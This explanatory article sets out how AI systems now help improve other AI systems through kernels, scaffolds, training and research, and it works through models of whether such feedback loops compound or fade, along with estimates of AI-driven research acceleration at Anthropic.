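# Recursive self-improvement through AI systems that optimise one another

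## What it means for AI systems to optimise one another

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps make better AI, which is then better at making further improvements. For example, an AI model might find a faster way to run matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in training a large language model, on a particular chip. Engineers then add the faster code to the software that trains the next model, which makes that model a little cheaper to train, or a little better for the same money. The next model then searches for further speed-ups. Google has carried out at least part of this process. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent, built on the company's Gemini models, that cut Gemini's own training time by 1%.

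People disagree about whether gains as small as one per cent could add up to something dramatic, often because they have different loops in mind or different thresholds for calling a loop recursive self-improvement.

### One program or many

The word "self" suggests a single program that edits its own source code, a case computer scientists have long studied. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in the 2000s, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Real software can almost never supply such a proof, so later systems instead make a change, measure the score, and keep whichever version does better, as described in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that prepare training data.

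In the matrix-multiplication loop, the searching model improves a successor and does not change its own weights (the numbers that training sets). This is mutual optimisation, the form of recursive self-improvement in which two or more AI systems improve one another. The systems can be successive generations or contemporaries. One model may write exercises for another, or a coding agent may rewrite the program that runs a research agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, accordingly treats the "self" as purely structural, meaning that the process feeds back into itself, whichever machines take part.

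Eric Drexler made an early argument for this picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that advances in AI will let people automate and speed up human tasks bit by bit. The parts of AI research that nobody has automated yet are human tasks, so advances in AI will speed them up too, including the work of automating the rest. His argument doesn't require an agent that modifies itself, and he thought it safer to have stable systems build other stable systems. In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler describes thousands of specialised tools, each making coding, data preparation or experiment tracking a little easier, while people still connect many of the pieces. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, likewise treats the thing that improves as a whole research and development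 system, including its researchers, computers and testing procedures.

The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes "easy" from "hard" recursive self-improvement. In the easy kind, AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI. In the hard kind, an AI produces a more efficient version of itself that keeps the same memories and goals. Current systems offer evidence mainly about the easy kind.

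The word "mutual" is open to a fair objection, because today's swarms of agents are mostly copies of one trained model, as Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Salvaggio also argues that a closed loop without varied input degrades, like a microphone next to its own speaker. *From AGI to ASI* partly agrees, conceding that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial and that groups of them gain mostly by working in parallel. Still, different models do sometimes work on the same problem. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), the engineers switched between the GPT and Claude model families when progress stalled. They also tried other remedies, so their experience is only weak evidence that the variety helped.

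### Four channels

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, offer a compact notation for any loop of this sort. Let Xₖ be the thing under improvement at version k, Φₖ the feedback on it, and Iₖ the improver, meaning whatever proposes, tests and applies the changes. Then

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Ordinary optimisation repeats this line with the same I every time. The loop becomes recursive when a better X leads to a better I in a later round. AI systems now improve one another this way through four channels. The channels differ in where the feedback comes from and in cycle time, which is how long an improvement takes to increase the ability to make further improvements.

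The most concrete way for AI systems to optimise one another is to improve the software and chips that models run on. An AI system may rewrite a kernel (a short program that carries out one heavy calculation on a chip), a scheduling rule in a data centre, or a circuit in a future processor. New code is easy to evaluate because a computer can check that it gives the right answers and then time it. In the kernel project, people set the objective, the constraints and the rule for accepting changes. Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote the candidates, each of which had to pass tests of correctness and speed. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports finding better rules for managing fast memory in two days, where earlier work had taken people months. The full cycle is much slower than the search. Faster training code helps only after someone trains a model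 with it, which can take months. A better circuit helps only after a factory makes the chip and a data centre installs it, which probably takes a year or more.

AI can also improve the scaffold (or harness), the program that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. A scaffold is ordinary code, so another agent can rewrite it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) does this with two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent works on AI research tasks, trying to raise the score of a piece of code. In the outer loop, an agent edits the inner agent's program, and each accepted rewrite is the starting point for the next round. Candidates are selected by their scores on those tasks, under a rule that the agents cannot change. Every candidate gets the same budget per task, so it can win only by searching better. Nobody has to retrain a model, so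 a round takes about as long as testing a candidate, plausibly hours or days. One difficulty is that the score measures an agent's current performance, and as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes, the best current agent will not necessarily produce the strongest descendants.

Another channel is training, where one model supplies tasks or feedback that change another model's weights. Liu and colleagues describe R-Zero, in which a "Challenger" sets problems for a "Solver" and training alternates between the two, so that improvement in each pushes the other to improve. Absolute Zero, a related system, generates its own reasoning tasks and checks the answers by running code. The quality of the judge varies more in this channel than in the others. Running a program shows whether it works, but there is no comparable test for a research plan, so developers often have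 another model grade it. Liu and colleagues warn that noise and bias in such automated feedback can push updates in the wrong direction. Each round of improvement requires a round of training, which may take days for a small experimental model and weeks or months for a leading one.

The last channel is the research that produces the successor, and it is the broadest because it includes work on the other three. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from the company that makes Claude, gives an unusually clear example of how people and AI divide this work. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of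 the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000 in computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Outside such experiments, too, Anthropic's staff still decide which problems matter and which results to trust. Each cycle lasts as long as it takes to release a new generation of model. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an essay on the mathematics of intelligence explosions, writes that the steps in many such loops could take months or years.

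### Compute and efficiency

All of these channels use computing power, or "compute", and arguments about the loop often depend on which kind. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, including training small trial models, comparing methods, and runs that fail. Inference compute goes into running finished models, including any that are doing the research.

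Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. They found no data on how much of AI companies' research spending goes to inference. This gap matters because AI systems that do research run on inference compute.

Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability, so it doubles when a new method reaches the same level with half the compute. Their simplest measure is the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates of the yearly gain they collect range from 1.5-fold for the main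 phase of training at small scale to tenfold for the whole process of making a model. The estimates vary widely, partly because they cover different things and partly because companies have published little about the compute behind recent models.

Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A company that triples its training compute while its algorithms become three times as efficient has nine times the effective compute. More training compute requires more chips and electricity, or longer runs, whereas better algorithms come from research, which AI systems might speed up. The 1% cut in training time raises algorithmic efficiency by about 1%, and tripling efficiency would take around 110 successive cuts of that size.

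### From Good to Yudkowsky

The argument behind recursive self-improvement dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that, because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

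Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because each machine might design a better one but by a smaller margin each time, until progress all but stops. His argument needs a further premise, and the philosopher David Chalmers proposed one in 2010, the proportionality thesis that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes it along with some thirty other formulations from sixty years of writing on the subject. Whether anything like Chalmers's thesis holds is an empirical question, and most of the present disagreement is about the answer.

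The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Its origin is unclear, but Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, with popularising it, and plausibly with coining it, in work from 2001. Yudkowsky wrote of a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. In his account, dramatic self-improvement would come only after the program broadly understood its own workings. In 2007, Stephen Omohundro similarly defined a self-improving AI as one that understands its own behaviour and makes changes to itself.

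The seed AI was a narrower idea than Good's, since it was a single mind working on its own code. Good had written about machines that design other machines, which is already close to mutual optimisation. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the phrase to many more readers, but it still described an early AI designing an improved version of itself. The loops that AI companies now run look more like Good's version.

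### The dispute over the definition

In 2026 the term "recursive self-improvement" spread well beyond specialists. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes its surge on social media to Anthropic's report. People who use the term agree that AI capabilities feed back into AI improvement, but they disagree about how much feedback it requires. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, groups their views. For the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, any feedback counts. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's report, reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people. That has not happened yet, though by Karpathy's definition recursive self-improvement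 began some time ago and includes the 1% saving at Google.

Cunningham and colleagues point out a drawback of the loosest sense, which is that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity has contributed to its own improvement, as when blacksmiths used hammers to make better hammers. Ord deliberately keeps the term loose enough to include cases where humans do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon stop. This has the advantage of leaving the outcome open.

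Lambert's threshold identifies what worries people, but it is hard to apply as events unfold. Burtsev argues that a loop can start amplifying its own gains before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be fast without such amplification.

Full autonomy doesn't determine how fast research progresses. If each new idea is much harder to find than the last, a company could automate all its research and still see progress slow down. AI progress might also speed up a great deal while people still choose the problems. Clark has since distinguished the two, calling a system that designs its own successor the "maximalist" version and a compounding speed-up of the AI companies' own productivity the "prosaic" one.

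In all of these cases, technical papers add the condition that an improvement must affect how later improvements are made. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* requires that a change the system keeps alter how it produces the next improvement. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which concerns robots, is stricter and requires the improved system to use what it has acquired to help produce a version better than itself. A program that tunes a thousand kernels by a fixed procedure would fail both tests, unless the faster kernels led to a better model for it to search with.

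In what follows, recursive self-improvement means that AI helps make better AI, which must then be better at making further improvements. This inclusive sense covers cases where people still do most of the work or the gains die away. Self-sustaining acceleration, a term taken from Cunningham and colleagues, means AI progress that speeds up even when nobody adds human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

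## When small gains compound and when they fade

Suppose a group of AI systems becomes 3% better at AI research in each improvement cycle, meaning one round of proposing a change, testing it, adopting it and putting it to use. If a cycle takes 60 days, ability doubles after 24 cycles, or about 3.9 years. The gains compound like interest in a savings account, at a constant rate of roughly 20% a year for as long as the pattern lasts.

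### Shorter cycles

Better systems might also work faster, shortening each cycle in proportion to ability. The second cycle would then take a little over 58 days, the third under 57, and the same 24 cycles about 2.9 years. The cycle times form a geometric series that sums to 2,060 days, so infinitely many cycles would fit into 5.6 years, and ability would become infinite. Ray Solomonoff described a similar case in 1985. If AI took over the work of doubling computer speeds, and the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, the next six months, and speed would become infinite after four years.

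Real machines will not become infinitely capable, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026) describes what that would require. Two conditions must both hold: infinitely many cycles must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up without limit. If cycles never get shorter than some minimum, ability stays finite at every date, however much each cycle adds. Cycles of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their total length grows without limit.

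Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can approach zero. The fastest loops, such as rewriting a scaffold, affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and every loop probably has a minimum cycle time.

If cycles in this example cannot be shorter than 20 days, they reach that minimum after 38 rounds, about 3.8 years from the start, when ability has roughly tripled. After that, the systems complete just over 18 cycles a year, each improving ability by 3%, and growth settles at about 72% a year. Growth does accelerate, but only from one steady rate to a higher one. Ord expects a real intelligence explosion to follow a similar path, with growth rising from a human-speed rate to a machine-speed rate and later levelling off.

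### Shrinking gains

If the cycle stays at 60 days but each gain is 5% smaller than the one before (3%, then 2.85%, then 2.71%), ability rises by about 52% after 24 cycles, whereas steady gains would have doubled it. It eventually levels off near 1.8 times the starting point. With faster cycles, ability would reach this plateau sooner, but the plateau would be no higher.

The exact way gains shrink matters in theory but sometimes hardly matters in practice. If each cycle's gain were 3% divided by the cycle's number (0.3% on the tenth cycle, 0.03% on the hundredth), ability would grow without limit but take about six billion cycles to double.

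These examples assume a size for each gain. In a real research programme, the size rises as better AI makes research more productive and falls as the easy improvements run out.

### The reproduction number

Burtsev puts both effects into one equation. The model measures ability by how cheaply an AI system can complete a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard, on a logarithmic scale, so that equal steps represent equal percentage savings. Recursive gain is how much a small increase in this ability raises the productivity of later AI research. Pass-through is the fraction of that gain which survives testing, review and deployment and reaches the next system. Diminishing returns are the rate at which research becomes less productive as ability rises. Together they give the reproduction number:

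R = (recursive gain × pass-through) ÷ diminishing returns

When a company's AI becomes slightly better than it would otherwise have been, the company has used up some easy improvements. The next ones are harder, which erodes its lead. But one cycle later, the better AI makes the company's research more productive, which adds to the lead. If R is above 1, the addition outweighs the erosion and the lead grows from cycle to cycle, while below 1 it dies away. For instance, with a recursive gain of 3, a pass-through of 0.5 and diminishing returns of 2, R is 0.75. Raising the pass-through to 0.8 lifts R to 1.2 without any change in the AI itself.

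Feedback can still add a lot when R is below 1. Suppose R is 0.6 and a company permanently enlarges its research team. The loop adds 0.6 of the original effect, then 0.36, then 0.216, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times what the larger team would have achieved without feedback. At an R of 0.9, the total would be ten times.

Pass-through applies to the extra gain, not to the total amount of work. Suppose that reviewers always reject half of what a company's coding agents write. If the agents write 10% more code, the company still gets 10% more accepted code, so the rejections slow the company down but don't change R. R falls if the reviewers can't keep up and 10% more code leads to only 5% more accepted code.

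*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a company diverts some of its AI labour from improving capabilities to other uses, such as safety. In its example, diverting a constant share only delays runaway growth. Growth becomes ordinary exponential growth if the diverted share rises as ability does, reaching 47% when ability has grown tenfold and 85% when it has grown a thousandfold.

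### Why more compute need not change R

More computing power makes research faster, as do more money and more staff. In Burtsev's basic model none of these changes R. A company that does twice as much research collects the benefits of better AI sooner, but it also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the balance between the two stays the same. The growth rate of a small lead, λ, satisfies

λ = v × σ × (R × e^(−λτ) − 1)

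where v is the pace of progress, σ the strength of diminishing returns and τ the cycle time. When R equals 1, λ is zero at any pace. A larger v makes a growing lead grow faster, but it can't turn a shrinking lead into a growing one.

The same equation limits how fast a lead can grow. As v becomes very large, the bracket must shrink towards zero for λ to remain finite, so λ approaches ln(R)/τ. A lead can therefore multiply by R at most once per cycle, because an improvement can't help produce the next one until someone puts it to use.

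If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes half a year, a lead would grow by only about 1.6% a year at the slow starting pace in Burtsev's scenarios, too little to notice. With a hundred times the research throughput, it would grow by about 34% a year. More throughput could not raise the growth rate above 44%, but halving the cycle time would raise that limit to about 107%.

Burtsev adds the qualification that compute can sometimes change R as well. Extra chips might let a company test more of its agents' proposals, which would raise pass-through. How far research labour and compute can replace each other is a separate empirical question.

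Li and colleagues find the same limit in a model where AI has taken over all research labour. They take their numbers from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and others, whose central estimates imply an R of about 1.39. Without a delay, ability in the model becomes infinite in about 17 months. Any fixed delay prevents this, but growth can still be extremely fast because the gain per cycle keeps rising, unlike the constant 3% above. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of ability eventually doubles every 6.4 months, so a system that had improved a hundredfold would have improved ten-thousandfold about six months later.

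Since throughput and R are separate, faster progress is weak evidence that gains are amplifying. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each comparable improvement takes more work, if total work grows fast enough. The amount of work has been growing. Developers and their coding agents made 7.38 billion commits (saved sets of code changes) on GitHub in September 2026, over five times as many as a year earlier. Sunehag adds that machine computation per improvement can rise while human effort per improvement falls. Whether research is getting harder may therefore depend on whether one counts human or machine work.

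### Two systems that improve each other

Two systems can amplify gains together even when neither can alone. For example, a coding agent might speed up training software while a model writes training exercises. If each has an R of 0.6, its gains would die away in isolation. Suppose each also has a cross-effect of 0.5, so that one unit of gain in either system produces half a unit in the other a cycle later.

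If the coding agent now gains one unit, a cycle later it has 0.6 of a unit and the exercise writer has 0.5, for a total of 1.1. After a second cycle they have 0.61 and 0.60, for a total of 1.21, and after a third the total is 1.33. The pair's combined gain is growing by 10% a cycle.

For any number of systems, Burtsev arranges these effects in a matrix, with each system's own number on the diagonal and the cross-effects elsewhere. The joint reproduction number is the spectral radius of the matrix, which here is the factor by which gains multiply per cycle once they have settled into a stable mix. For two systems with the same R of their own, it reduces to

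joint R = own R + √(one cross-effect × the other)

In this case the joint number is 0.6 + √(0.5 × 0.5), or 1.1. Because the cross-effects are multiplied together, setting either one to zero brings the joint number back to 0.6. This would happen if the coding agent sped up the exercise writer's training but nobody used the exercises to train the coding agent.

One-way help can look convincing at first, however. The total gain after one cycle is again 1.1, so measuring a single cycle would not distinguish the two cases. The total later falls to 0.96 and then 0.76. Weak help in return may not be enough to prevent this decline. With cross-effects of 0.5 and 0.1, the joint number is about 0.82, and the weaker effect would have to exceed 0.32 before the pair amplified its gains.

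Burtsev's examples are companies and countries, and the formal proof of the joint threshold covers only feedback without delay. In one scenario, three organisations each have an R below 1 but share improvements freely. They get from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, despite putting in 20% less effort than the baseline. In another, closed laboratories put in the full baseline effort and the leading one has an R of exactly 1, but the same step takes them 6.1 years. Burtsev chose all of these values for illustration, so they show only that sharing could matter more than effort.

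### The elasticity condition

Cunningham and colleagues arrive at almost the same threshold using economics. Their basic quantity is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more researchers produce 0.4% more improvements a year, the elasticity of improvements with respect to researchers is 0.4.

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ the amount by which it improves each year, and C the capabilities of AI models. Progress in efficiency accelerates by itself if

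ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

where ε(Ȧ, A) means the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, and so on. The first term covers the direct effect of existing efficiency on the search for more of it, which usually includes diminishing returns. The product covers the AI loop, in which better algorithms make more capable models and more capable models find better algorithms. The threshold is 1 because percentage growth is Ȧ divided by A. When A rises by 1%, Ȧ must rise by more than 1% for that ratio to increase. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, economists have found the first term well below 1 on its own.

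Moving the first term to the other side gives

ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ, A)) > 1

This ratio has the same form as Burtsev's R, with feedback in the numerator and diminishing returns in the denominator. The two teams derived their thresholds independently, which is some reassurance that the algebra is right but is not evidence about the values of the terms.

### Is the loop above the threshold now?

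To estimate those values, Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. They conclude that acceleration would sustain itself if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

Algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year, and so has research effort, which suggests that 1% more effort eventually gives 1% more efficiency. A 1% rise in efficiency is worth about 0.065 index points. For the gains not to fade, those 0.065 points must in turn be worth at least 1% more research effort, or about 15% for a full point.

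They then estimate how much each point has raised productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later Anthropic survey, staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. In Burtsev's terms, R would be a little under 0.6, which is below the threshold but enough to more than double the long-run growth that outside inputs produce.

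All of these inputs have weaknesses. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the main phase of training, and is only one of several estimates. If the other inputs stay the same, the lowest estimate, 1.5-fold a year, raises the threshold to about 42% a point. The highest, tenfold, lowers it to about 7%, which would put the loop above it already. The conclusion about whether the loop is above the threshold therefore depends on a number that researchers know only very roughly.

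The estimate of growth in research effort is no more certain. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The two rates should be weighted by how much companies spend on each, but nobody outside the companies knows the shares. The threefold estimate also leaves out the recent surge in AI labour. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort has grown much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort has achieved less and the threshold is higher.

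Chan's working paper, by contrast, suggests a lower threshold of about 11%, because its central estimates put the return to research at about 1.39 rather than the 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use. The difference matters more if AI takes over all research and effective labour rises in step with software quality. The loop would then clearly amplify its gains at a return of 1.39, whereas a return of 1 would put it exactly on the boundary between compounding and fading.

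The 0.065 points come from the slope between the index and training compute across many models. Applying that slope to efficiency gains assumes that a better algorithm is as good as more compute at any scale. But many algorithmic advances help large training runs much more than small ones. If compute stopped growing, such advances might improve capabilities far less than the slope implies.

The 9% is the least reliable number. Staff estimated their own speed-up, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. A separate survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2 to 4% a point. Research output also rises by less than people's speed at their tasks, because research needs compute as well as people. Finally, the staff survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points describe a different model.

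Most of these problems suggest that 9% is too high, but one suggests it is too low. The figure is an average over more than a year, and the value of a point has probably been rising, so recent points could be worth much more.

In a note for METR, two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say that the most uncertain link is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution seems right. The estimate is only a weak reason to doubt that the loop already sustains itself, and it is of little use for predicting next year.

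### Assumptions behind the models

Both models represent AI ability as a single number, so a system that became excellent at writing kernels but no better at choosing research questions would count as somewhat better at research. Both also hold their coefficients roughly constant over the period in question, although the loop could change them.

The calibration depends on further assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, AI agents and experiments into a single measure of effort, and assume that AI effort will affect algorithms just as human effort has. They infer the return to research from a period when efficiency grew at a steady rate, so the method would stop working if growth began to accelerate. They also leave out the financial loop in which better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips, partly because they expect it to be slower. Including this loop could only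 strengthen the feedback.

### Why amplification may not last

R can be above 1 now and still fall as a research programme advances. Burtsev illustrates this by assuming that a research paradigm, meaning a broad approach such as today's neural networks, contains a limited supply of improvements. As ability approaches the paradigm's limit, diminishing returns become more severe, without bound, so R must eventually drop below 1.

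In these scenarios, pass-through starts at one half and rises as AI improves, so R can rise before it falls. With a recursive gain of 3, R starts at 0.75 and passes 1 when ability has covered about 11% of the distance to the limit. It peaks at 1.06 and falls back below 1 by about 30%. Burtsev places human-level AI at 50% of that distance and superintelligence at 80%, and uses a cycle time of half a year.

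| Recursive gain | Highest R | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.11 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.29 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates are not forecasts. Burtsev set the 24 years to match expert surveys, which put human-level AI at around 2050, and concedes that there is no direct evidence for the values of recursive gain, diminishing returns or the rise in pass-through. The pattern is still informative. With a recursive gain of 3, amplification is weak and ends long before human-level AI, but the loop as a whole roughly halves the time needed to reach it. The biggest effects come later, between human-level AI and superintelligence.

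Such a limit applies to one paradigm. A new architecture or training method could raise it and lift R above 1 again, so amplification might come in several bursts with slower periods between them. Sunehag describes a similar S-shaped pattern, in which a method develops slowly, then spreads and brings rapid progress, then yields less as people use up its opportunities, until another method starts a new curve. An AI that is good at refining the current method may or may not be good at finding the next one. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect elasticities to change, for example when AI speeds up only some parts of model development and the remaining parts limit overall progress.

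Ord also notes that even the best possible neural network might fall far short of what a better kind of algorithm could do with the same compute, and that available training data lack much of the information needed in some fields. An explosion could stop at any of these ceilings, well below the limits of intelligence. Even without amplification, a tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, because it would pack a decade of progress into each year.

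Measurements over a limited period can't show how far the process will go. Suppose a measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In many economic models, growth that accelerates like this reaches infinity by a finite date, but Ord shows that the same pattern could continue indefinitely with ability finite at every date. The outcome depends on the relationship between ability and progress throughout the future, and a measured elasticity above 1 describes only that relationship so far.

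It may also be hard to detect acceleration in time to respond. Using their version of the model without delays, Li and colleagues calculate how long an ideal observer, who sees every new idea as it arrives, would need to distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential growth with a 5% chance of error. If each idea improves AI by 1%, the observer needs 130 ideas, which take about 6.6 months to arrive on average and leave about ten months before the model reaches infinity. If progress comes in a few large jumps that each double ability, the observer needs only nine jumps, but these take about 17 months and leave less than two months. Real observers have less information, mainly published papers, model releases and what companies choose to report.

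## The case that the loop will accelerate AI progress

People who expect the loop to accelerate AI progress believe, in effect, that R is already above 1 or will pass 1 as AI takes over more of the research. They have long argued in general terms that AI is well suited to this work, and since November 2026 they have also had a measurement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's recent progress at about twice its earlier rate and attributes most of the increase to AI, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

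### Why AI research suits AI

Most AI research happens on computers. Someone thinks of a change to a training method, writes the code, runs an experiment and looks at the score. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, compares this with mathematics, where AI systems have solved hundreds of important open problems, including a Millennium Prize problem that took 88 hours. Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI companies need this ability less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians prove conjectures largely to gain understanding, while a company wants a recipe that trains a better model, even if no one knows why it works. Working through long lists of minor ideas would therefore be worth far more in AI research than in mathematics.

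Patel's example is the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Many researchers had seen the value of attention, its central mechanism, before the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years sooner. He may be right, but the discovery looks easier in hindsight than it was, because we don't see the equally promising combinations that would have failed. Checking an idea also takes more computation than in mathematics. A computer can usually verify a formal proof with little, but a new training method may need a large trial run before anyone knows whether it helps.

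Once a company has a model that can do this work, it can run as many copies as its inference compute allows, day and night, and each copy can write code much faster than a person. Human researchers take years to train, and each has to learn separately. A better model can replace every copy of the old one within days, so all the copies share any gain in research skill, along with any new blind spots. The new copies then start on the next model with more skill, and they finish sooner if they have found quicker ways to test ideas.

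*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives more reasons to expect companies to automate software research before chip design or manufacturing. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the training data for it and observe their own staff doing it. It also involves shorter delays, as Forethought estimated that training a new leading model takes about three months and fine-tuning an existing one takes much less, whereas a new chip factory takes years.

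### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Cotra's calculation starts from effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, researchers must get all of the extra progress from efficiency. Suppose each had contributed one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, efficiency must contribute three, or three times its old rate. If efficiency had supplied two-thirds of earlier progress, it would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of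 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, and combines them with a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

pace of software progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute continues on its previous trajectory, doubling the pace of software progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

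The remaining assumption is that ideas get harder to find. Growth in staff and compute used to make up for this. But faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, while the human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, so the contribution from AI must keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, the necessary speed-up is about tenfold.

This correction can be large. Suppose, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that efficiency normally triples every year and that each doubling of efficiency doubles the effort needed for the same percentage gain. Six months at twice the usual pace would leave efficiency 1.7 times higher than it would otherwise have been. Keeping up that pace would then take 1.7 times the research effort and, with equal weights, three times the labour, so the initial fourfold speed-up becomes twelvefold. After three months, the speed-up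 would be about sevenfold. But six months at three times the usual pace would require an 81-fold speed-up, which seems far too high. The top of Cotra's range is therefore hard to believe unless the acceleration is very recent or ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than assumed here.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, and Cotra notes how well this fits the estimate. This is some support, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the estimate could match many reports because a three-month difference in timing can move it from sevenfold to twelvefold.

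A tenfold speed-up in this sense is much stronger than a tenfold increase in staff. Ten times as many people rarely get ten times as much done, because they have to coordinate and some work must happen in sequence. Cotra compares the effect to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have achieved it at Anthropic.

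### Other weights for labour and compute

The equal weights are a convenient assumption, and the result is sensitive to them. If labour has weight α, multiplying the pace of software progress by s takes s^(1/α) times the labour. Before any correction for harder ideas, this gives:

| Weight on labour | Labour needed to double software progress | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |
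| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |

A low weight on labour makes the implied speed-up of researchers larger, but it weakens the case for future acceleration. A very large inferred speed-up therefore does not clearly support predictions of an explosion. With a weight of 0.3, doubling labour again would raise the pace of progress by only 23%, compared with 41% at equal weights and 62% at 0.7.

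The weight of 0.55 comes from a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to question another of Cotra's assumptions, that experiment compute stayed on its old path. As researchers got faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. If software progress became 2.5 times as fast with no extra compute, a weight of 0.55 implies 5.3 times the labour. If experiment compute also doubled relative to its old path, three times the labour would be enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration when the extra compute is included, whereas METR guessed about 80%.

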